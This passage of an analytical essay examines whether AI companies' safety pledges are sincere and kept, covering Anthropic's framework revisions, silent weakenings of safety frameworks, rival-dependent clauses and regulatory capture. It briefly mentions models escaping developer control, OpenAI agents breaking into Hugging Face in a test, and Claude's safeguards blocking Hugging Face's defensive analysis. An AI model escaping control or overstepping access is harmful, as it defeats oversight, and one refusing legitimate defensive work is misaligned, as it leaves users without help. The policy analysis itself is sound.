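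The refusal is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than most pledges, at least about surveillance and weapons. A company that only wanted good publicity might have given up 1% of its revenue, but Anthropic kept its position after the government had announced a much more dangerous penalty, saying that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change it. The surge in users was also hard to foresee. Some of the company's backers feared that the refusal would damage its brand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*. The refusal is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would act if caution meant holding back its best model.

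### Investors

Investors may prefer a careful company because they expect it to have fewer accidents, lawsuits and bans. They may also like a company's warnings that its model is dangerous, because these imply that the model is powerful.

Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press in September 2026 that AI companies warning about their own products appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, according to the agency's report in the Los Angeles Times. Midterm elections were approaching, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to sell shares. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors. The agency also reported that after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, quit in protest and called for a pause in development, the companies used the attention to highlight their own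 safety efforts.

The report establishes that the companies had a motive and that the timing suited them, but it includes no insider account or document describing such a plan. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that people want to know AI is being developed safely.

Anthropic's prospectus makes little of alarm about AI, which is surprising if alarm attracts investors. It does say that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it spends about 94 pages on risks of all kinds. But the finance professor Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common when companies go public. After a close reading, thezvi concluded that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and was trying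 to sound like a normal company. Investors have reason to see caution as a cost. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Morningstar calls safety central to the brand but tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what the company can earn from its best models.

Anthropic's share price is a less direct test of whether investors reward caution than it first seems. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay in training the company's next model, along with other safety measures and proposals for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading. That implies a starting price of about $91.50. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, so they had already regained more than $8 before that day's rise.

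Even the 8% is hard to interpret. Investors may have welcomed the safety measures, liked the prospect of laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals, or been relieved that the delay was only six weeks. To isolate the effect of a safety claim, a researcher would need a surprise announcement with little else in it, and would have to compare the company's shares with those of similar companies on the same day. A rise would still show only that investors expected to make more money, and they might expect that without believing the company was any safer.

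### Pledges in place of law

A company that seems to be dealing with a problem itself may reduce the pressure on lawmakers to act. If lawmakers act anyway, they may copy the company's existing practice into law. Either outcome appeals to a company that wants to avoid outside control.

Stosz, who used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies planned to set their own terms for audits and choose the auditors, and were not asking for more oversight from the center, which could provide it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, thought the talk served to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that a debate about human extinction draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI.

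In the same Los Angeles Times report, OpenAI answers that the industry needs independent auditors if the government won't regulate. This argument has some force, because Trump had shown little interest in regulation, and a pledge can't displace a law that wouldn't have passed anyway. But a pledge can still weaken the case for a law under the next government.

Whether a company will support a binding version of its own promise is better evidence of its motives. According to Parekh, Amodei's November proposals would require testing by the government or licensed third parties, who could block both releases and internal training. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic invited evaluators in to avoid regulation. But a company risks little by supporting a law that has no chance of passing.

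Anthropic's advocacy has earned it more hostility than goodwill from the Trump administration. In its prospectus, the company warns of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", which could include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It still told investors that it expected to keep speaking out. Democratic governors, however, quickly showed that they took the industry's warnings seriously, so the political value of a safety reputation may depend on who wins elections.

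### Marketing or conviction

Sacks, who accused Clark of fear-mongering, has also dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Albergotti judged in October 2025 that Clark and Amodei were sincere, and traced the quarrel to a real disagreement about the technology. In this account, Sacks expects gradual improvement and a competitive market, while Clark thinks that AI may learn to improve itself and that developers do not fully understand the systems they build. Someone with Clark's beliefs would issue warnings whether or not doing so helped sales.

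Albergotti was relying on experience of weighing corporate claims, but there is also documentary evidence. Amodei co-wrote a technical paper on AI safety problems in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so his concern cannot have begun as marketing for the company. The paper does not explain why Anthropic publicised a particular warning when it did in 2026, which is what the Associated Press's sources were questioning.

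## Do AI companies keep their safety promises?

A company can make a promise sincerely and still fail to keep it, so its record has to be examined separately from its sincerity. Companies' records are patchy. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish about themselves, and some companies have rewritten a promise before anyone could see whether they would keep it.

### The White House commitments

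The widest check so far covers the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. The study came out in August 2025, but the researchers collected evidence only until the end of 2024.

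The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 scored zero.

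A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, which is not proof that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with good defences has a reason not to describe them. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore a poor measure of how secure the companies were, though it shows how little of their security an outsider could confirm.

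The points can also mislead because the researchers accepted companies' own accounts of what they had done, and some indicators were easy to satisfy. One was whether the company advances AI safety research, which any large developer could show even if it had not signed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the public record does not make clear whether companies did anything they would not have done anyway.

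### A test from the chemical industry

To find out whether a pledge changes conduct, researchers need an independent measure of that conduct and a group of companies that did not sign. They had both for Responsible Care, a programme for US chemical companies. The industry's main trade association launched it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but the association had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

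Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared factories of similar size in the same industry. Members tended to pollute more than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly after the programme began.

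This does not prove that joining made companies worse, because they chose whether to join. Those with the worst reputations may have had the most to gain from joining and the most difficult pollution to clean up. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies that do little can still benefit from the programme's good reputation. Results also depend on what researchers measure. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants.

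Nobody could repeat either study for AI today. Developers do not report dangerous incidents or near misses to a public register the way factories report emissions. Nearly every leading developer has also signed some safety commitment, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### Promises that are hard to break

How often a company keeps its promises also depends on how much it promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework combining the developers' best provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could promise much more by adopting provisions that others already have.

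The study graded what the companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse. But the wording affects whether anyone could show that a company broke a promise. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and they usually leave the final decision to executives. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. If a developer promises only to keep risk at an "acceptable" level, it can nearly always claim to have kept that promise.

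California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine makes existing promises more binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less in the future.

Two developers revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both loosened them. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside specialists test its safeguards by attacking them. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that would oversee it, but the new version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also said that the company's arguments for a model's safety "will be updated" as its testing and understanding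 of threats developed, while the new one says they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public documents while improving its private practice, but outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened unless the company explains the changes.

### Silent revisions

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers explain such changes. It traces 710 instances of a commitment through 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. It counts a change as material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly the developer is bound, what the developer discloses or what happens as a result.

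The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu calculates it in two ways. On the strict standard, a change is silent unless the account makes clear that the commitment changed and in which direction. On the lenient standard, it is silent only if the account does not point to it at all. Microsoft, for example, changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence", so the change is silent on the strict standard but not on the lenient one.

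For example, OpenAI's 2025 revision contained 42 material changes, of which OpenAI's account fully identified 18, partly identified 14 and missed 10. The strict rate counts both the partly identified and the missed changes, giving (14 + 10) / 42, or 57%. The lenient rate counts only the missed changes, giving 10 / 42, or 24%. One of the missed changes concerned a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to models for testing, which the new version reduced to a clause on third-party evaluation that left the decision to OpenAI.

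Companies published accounts of eight of the 12 revisions. Across those eight, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Of the material changes developers made to commitments already in their frameworks, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a less prominent document. Zhu codes a change as a weakening even if it also strengthens the commitment in another respect. Without these mixed cases, the share falls to 70%. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if these are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. These counts don't show whether the additions made up for the losses, because a new duty to publish a report counts the same as a lost duty to stop training.

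On the strict standard, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore pointed to the two kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the weakenings. Zhu does not conclude that they meant to hide anything, because changelog writers may be more enthusiastic about what they have added. The comparison also rests on only 54 strengthenings, and half of the eight revisions had four or fewer.

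Language models did much of the coding. A version of Anthropic's Claude made the first pass through all 710 instances, and Zhu then reviewed the uncertain and disputed ones. Claude models also carried out the checks on the coding, so no human other than the author coded anything independently. Two other Claude models re-coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with the study on which changes were material, but much less on which ones the developer had announced. The lenient rate is especially fragile. It was 53% before a re-examination of the disputed cases and 30% afterwards, while the strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%. (Using Anthropic's model to judge Anthropic and its competitors is awkward, but the results hardly flatter the company. In its largest revision, 93% of the material changes to existing commitments were weakenings.)

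California now requires developers to justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the Californian law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, but these are too few revisions to judge the law. A company can plausibly satisfy both rules with a general explanation that leaves out individual commitments. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing every edit would also make changes easier to find, though readers would still have to work out which ones mattered. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its revisions, but not for the largest, which removed its promise to pause.

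### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic loosened that promise in stages. In September 2023 it committed to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic still promised to pause training if a model in training turned out to need stronger security than the company had in place. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

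Anthropic therefore did not reach the point where it had to pause, so it did not refuse to. The company wrote at the time that the collective action problem behind its decision had not yet arisen. But it had missed some smaller requirements. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls from the first year on its page of changes to the policy. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk.

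Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for removing the pause when it announced version 3.0. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. The results gave Anthropic enough reason to add its own safeguards, but were too weak to convince anyone else. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it expected to need later might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably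 require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. It wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly counts in its favor, because that is easier to criticise than a quiet redefinition. According to Firstpost, the company put more weight on its rivals in a statement to Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

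Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on it, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the promised protections in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect.

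Critics in the same discussion thought Anthropic had broken its word. One recalled hearing from employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had relied on the promise when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that few of the critics had specified who had promised what. Karnofsky also regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

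In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of these goals in October, nearly three months early, by completing an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. This is real work, but Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve, so meeting them is weaker evidence of restraint than keeping a promise to pause would have been.

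Anthropic still paused after it dropped the promise. In April 2026 it added a sentence to the policy making clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In November Amodei announced a training delay, which came with a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy is not known to have required either step, and Amodei described the training delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular danger. A company that slows down by choice is more careful than one that never does, but the old promise was meant to apply even when Anthropic might not want to slow down.

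### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic is not alone in linking its safeguards to what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues and Zhu describe such clauses in the frameworks of four leading developers:

| Developer | If a rival... | the developer may... |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | adjust its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | already poses a similar risk | count only the risk its own model adds when deciding on release |
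| Meta, 2025 | already makes the same harm possible | treat its model as below the threshold, which applies only to models that "uniquely" enable the harm |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | lacks equivalent safeguards | lower the safeguards it requires of itself |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | is close behind and cannot show that it has contained the risk | continue without a delay |

Some of these clauses come with conditions. When OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, it promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under its earlier clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

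That earlier clause complicates the charge that Anthropic abandoned an unconditional promise, because the old policy already allowed an exception. But version 3.0 reversed the default. Previously, Anthropic was committed to the safeguards unless a rival had gone ahead without them. Now it is committed to a delay only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals have contained the risk. Uncertainty about rivals, which used to favor caution, now leaves the company free to continue.

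Companies have a reasonable case for taking rivals into account. If criminals can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by blocking the same request. The argument is weaker for dangers that come from the developer's own systems, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make a model any less likely to sabotage the work of the company using it.

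The clauses also interact. If one developer misjudges a test and releases a dangerous model with weak filters, a second may relax its own filters in response, and a third can cite both to justify doing the same. Stelling and colleagues report that researchers worry standards could fall collectively in this way. They also report the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds would put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals took fewer precautions. In principle, rivals can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily to delay a model until it has.

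### Why companies drop promises

The best general defence of changing a safety promise came before Anthropic removed its pause. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that safety policies for AI cannot work like those for nuclear power, where engineers assess a limited set of accidents. AI developers have to prepare for systems that do not exist yet, and mature methods for managing their risks could take decades. He therefore argued that developers should publish rough commitments early, see what goes wrong and improve them, much as they do with their products. On this view, critics should care less about the rigour of an early commitment than about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

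This argument is persuasive about technical details. Nobody could have known in 2023 how often a company should test its models, or which tests would still be informative three years later. Many revisions may also loosen a policy because a cautious first draft demanded things that turned out to be useless or impossible. But the argument depends on people being able to see what changed, so a changelog that leaves out individual commitments is a serious defect if companies are to learn from each other's mistakes. It also matters what the company told people at the start. Google DeepMind described its first framework as "exploratory" and expected it to change significantly, whereas some Anthropic employees apparently presented theirs as binding.

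A company may drop a promise because it has learned something, because competitors have made the promise too hard to keep, or because it never intended the promise to be binding. The reason affects how far to trust the company's next promise.

If a company changes a safety commitment because it has learned something, it should be able to explain what it learned, and the change should make sense even if the company had no rivals. Anthropic's decision in 2024 to test its models every six months instead of every three seems to meet both conditions. The company had found that the shorter interval forced its staff to rush tests when they could have been improving them. The change was also convenient, because Anthropic had just missed a deadline, but it is unlikely that the company rewrote the policy merely to excuse a three-day delay.

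Competitive pressure is the better explanation when a company would keep its promise if its rivals did the same. Anthropic gave this reason for removing the pause, and the conditional promises in version 3.0 are consistent with it. The test would be whether Anthropic delayed a model when every competitor had adopted strong safeguards and matching them required a delay. Learning also played a part. Karnofsky maintained that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and ambiguous thresholds would have been a problem even without competition. That problem is a reason to write better thresholds or to rely on judgment about when to pause, but it does not by itself explain why the decision should depend on what other companies do.

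The most damaging explanation is that Anthropic never meant to pause. Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and doubted that any frontier developer would slow down much because of such a policy. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice. The policy did bind the company in smaller ways. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took sustained work by teams across the company. The employees who told outsiders that the policy was binding may well have believed it, even if some of their colleagues saw it as provisional.

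Of the three explanations, competitive pressure has the most direct support in Anthropic's case, because the company gave that reason itself even though doing so did some harm to its reputation. Outsiders have much less evidence about most other weakened promises. xAI gave no public reason for dropping its promise of outside testing, so it could have learned that the tests were useless, wanted to move faster, or never planned to run them.

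## Can safety rules hold competitors back?

A company that makes a safety pledge bears the costs alone, but a law can impose the same costs on its competitors. A company may have a commercial reason to ask for regulation, and Sacks and other critics say Anthropic is acting on it. How much a leading developer could gain depends partly on which companies a law covers and who pays for audits.

### How a company can gain from regulation

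George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule may be worth millions to each firm while costing each consumer too little to fight over, so firms lobby harder. Stigler thought that established firms especially wanted control over who could enter their market. The board that regulated US airlines approved no new major carrier in 40 years, an example that Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) applies to AI. But Stigler noticed that small firms often got more from regulators than their market share would suggest, because they had political weight of their own, so his theory doesn't predict that the largest firms always win.

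Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs. A company that cuts its prices to drive out a rival loses money first and may never get it back. If it can raise the rival's costs instead, it gains as soon as the rival charges more or produces less, even if the rival stays in business. The company can still profit when its own costs go up, as long as the market price rises by more than its cost per unit does. An industry-wide wage agreement, for example, raises costs more for firms that rely on labour than for firms that rely on machines.

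People who profit from a rule often have allies who believe in it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* uses the economists' phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the bans out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from them. An AI company could have both motives for supporting safety rules if it fears the technology it sells.

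### An audit that costs everyone the same

Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for an annual audit, and the audit costs $20 million whatever the developer's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. The small company may have to close or sell itself, and investors may hesitate to fund another like it. The large company pays a trivial sum and has one competitor fewer. (A fixed fee gives the surviving companies little reason to raise their prices, so it helps large firms mainly by keeping small ones out.)

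If lawmakers exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing while the large one still pays 0.1% of its revenue. The burden is then heaviest for a company just over the threshold, which pays 4% of its revenue for the audit. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more in revenue but has to pay $20 million for the audit.

Real audits could cost much more. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative. That $200 million a year is about 0.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in June 2026, but it would be 40% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. No law requires anything so expensive, but if a leading developer persuaded lawmakers to make its own practice the legal standard, competitors would be protected only if they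 fell below a size threshold.

### Details that decide who pays

Anthropic (2026) proposed such a threshold in June in its Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies covered as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. The threshold would therefore exempt the startups that critics say Anthropic wants to crush. But the spending test would cover a well-funded newcomer with hardly any revenue, which is the kind of startup most likely to threaten the leaders.

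California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two AI safety laws that Anthropic supported, also use a $500 million revenue threshold. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that startups dispute whether the threshold spares them the cost of compliance. For example, a large customer might ask every supplier for the same documents that the law requires from the largest companies.

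Even with a threshold that protects startups, a safety law can cost some large developers more than others. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic already had such programmes, so the law would cost it little, while a rival without them would have to set them up. That literally raises rivals' costs, but so does any safety law that works. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and matched existing industry practice, while stricter bills failed.

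Licensing causes delay as well as cost. In August 2026 Sacks called testing and approving models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicted "pure regulatory capture" and a Chinese victory, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). A small company has less cash to survive a long wait. But regulators would review the most capable models first, so licensing would also give officials power over the leading developers.

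A company might also benefit if the evaluators favoured it. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks wrote that the evaluator METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative reports that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. This connects METR to Anthropic but doesn't show that any evaluation was biased. In its framework, Anthropic suggests safeguards against such conflicts, including financial disclosure, pooled funding and the random assignment of evaluators in high-stakes cases.

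Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, distributes costs differently. Townhall argues that Amodei prefers audits because they are a fixed cost that startups cannot absorb, whereas liability grows with what a product does and would hurt Anthropic. It adds that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. But Anthropic's June framework proposes that complying with federal rules should give a developer no immunity under state law, and that fines should rise with global revenue. Relying on liability alone could also favour small, reckless developers, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A startup worth $100 million loses no more from a $10 billion disaster than from a $100 million one.

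A safety rule can favor either open-weight or closed developers, depending on how it treats open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall it or monitor its use. Anthropic could manage a law that required monitoring or the ability to withdraw a model, but an open-weight developer would find compliance nearly impossible. Townhall and The American Conservative both suspect that Anthropic would welcome this result, since cheap open models threaten its business. Such a rule also has a security rationale, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. The Trump administration instead exempted American open-weight models from its August 2026 framework for testing models before release, so the framework mainly affects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt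 U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

Finally, Congress can override state laws. A single national standard helps small companies more, relative to their size, than developers that can afford lawyers in every state. But an override also removes any state rules stricter than the federal one, and those rules mostly cover large companies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called another draft federal bill the best safety framework yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

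### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

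The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other department could suspend a model. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, and the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

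Safety advocates thought this was far too weak. thezvi collects many of their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law. He wrote that the judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model running. States would lose their own power to halt a dangerous model.

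Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, was milder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. But Bullock considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that gave the government more power to write new rules and to shut down models in an emergency, and warned that without licences, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits.

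In June, Anthropic said that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, questioned whether the draft met that standard.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied two days after the leak. thezvi quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said the danger thresholds came from Californian law and that it was "probably time" to reconsider them. He defended the role of the courts because officials could abuse the power to halt a model, but agreed that "the bar can’t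 be so high that the power never gets used". He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state law and was looking for ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. He also pointed out that a court could halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, which even thezvi called a big improvement.

The draft is poor evidence that leading firms seek heavy rules. A developer that wanted to burden its rivals with compliance costs would ask for broad coverage, expensive tests and a regulator quick to block releases. Anthropic proposed weaker enforcement than a bill already before Congress. Sacks still attacked the draft, warning that a lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

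Stigler's theory fits better, because it predicts that an industry will seek rules it can accept. Under the draft, one fairly mild federal law would replace the growing set of state laws that large developers face. OpenAI and Google would benefit as much as Anthropic, so this would be capture by the whole industry rather than a way for one company to burden the others. thezvi thought Anthropic's policy team had put the company's business interests and concerns about political risk ahead of safety.

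More charitably, the override may have been needed to win votes in Congress, where Cimino noted that some members were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had also lobbied against an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and that this lobbying angered White House officials. Amodei's November proposals, six weeks after the leak, were much stricter. The company may have changed its mind about the risks, or it may have found the October draft too embarrassing to defend.

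### Restricted access and Project Glasswing

A developer can also affect competition by deciding who gets to use its best model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses it to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. The security reason for restricting access is that attackers could also use the model to find flaws, and defenders need time to write and install fixes. Anthropic also loses sales by restricting access, at least in the short run.

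The competition objection is that members get access their rivals cannot buy. A bank inside the consortium can fix its systems before a bank outside it, and a security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, reports an argument from the competition-policy site ProMarket that Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. ProMarket added that AI firms have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access.

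Section 1 covers agreements between companies, so a developer that declined on its own to sell its model would be harder to challenge. For most kinds of cooperation, courts ask whether the arrangement stays reasonably tied to its stated purpose and whether the members designed it to serve their own competitive interests. As aicentral notes, the challenger does not have to prove the safety reason is insincere. Companies also have little official guidance, because the government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and has not replaced them.

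No court has tested the argument against Glasswing, and much would depend on how Anthropic chose the members and how long they kept their advantage. If it admitted a security firm but refused an equally capable competitor that could protect as many people, the security justification for limiting access would look weak. In June, Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public, which suggests that the restriction on Mythos Preview was not simply a way to keep advanced models exclusive. But Fable 5 came with filters on cybersecurity work that can also block defenders. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack because of Claude's safeguards, so it used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model.

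### Lobbying against rules

Companies can also gain an advantage by keeping rules weak. When a safety bill fails, a developer with few safeguards saves more than a careful one, and delays hurt a developer more when its lead is short. In the spring of 2026, a draft executive order would have asked companies to give the government access to new models 90 days before release. Townhall puts the gap between the best closed models and Meta's open ones at about four months. If a company had to hold back a finished model for 90 days while its open-weight rivals did not, it would lose about three-quarters of that lead, compared with about a quarter for a 30-day wait.

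Sacks and members of the industry lobbied against the draft, and the order Trump signed in June asked for access "up to" 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes Sacks calling this a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their models. The stated objection was the burden on American business, and Sacks has consistently argued that delays would help China. Those reasons may well be sincere, but the change also protected the leading companies.

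OpenAI has opposed some rules that Anthropic supports. It objected to the AI safety language in a Massachusetts bill and suggested something closer to an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI also published a proposal for federal regulation in June. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal covered the override of state law in much more detail than how risks would be measured or who would assess them. Critics saw a similar pattern in Anthropic's draft, which they said had a broad override and weak enforcement.

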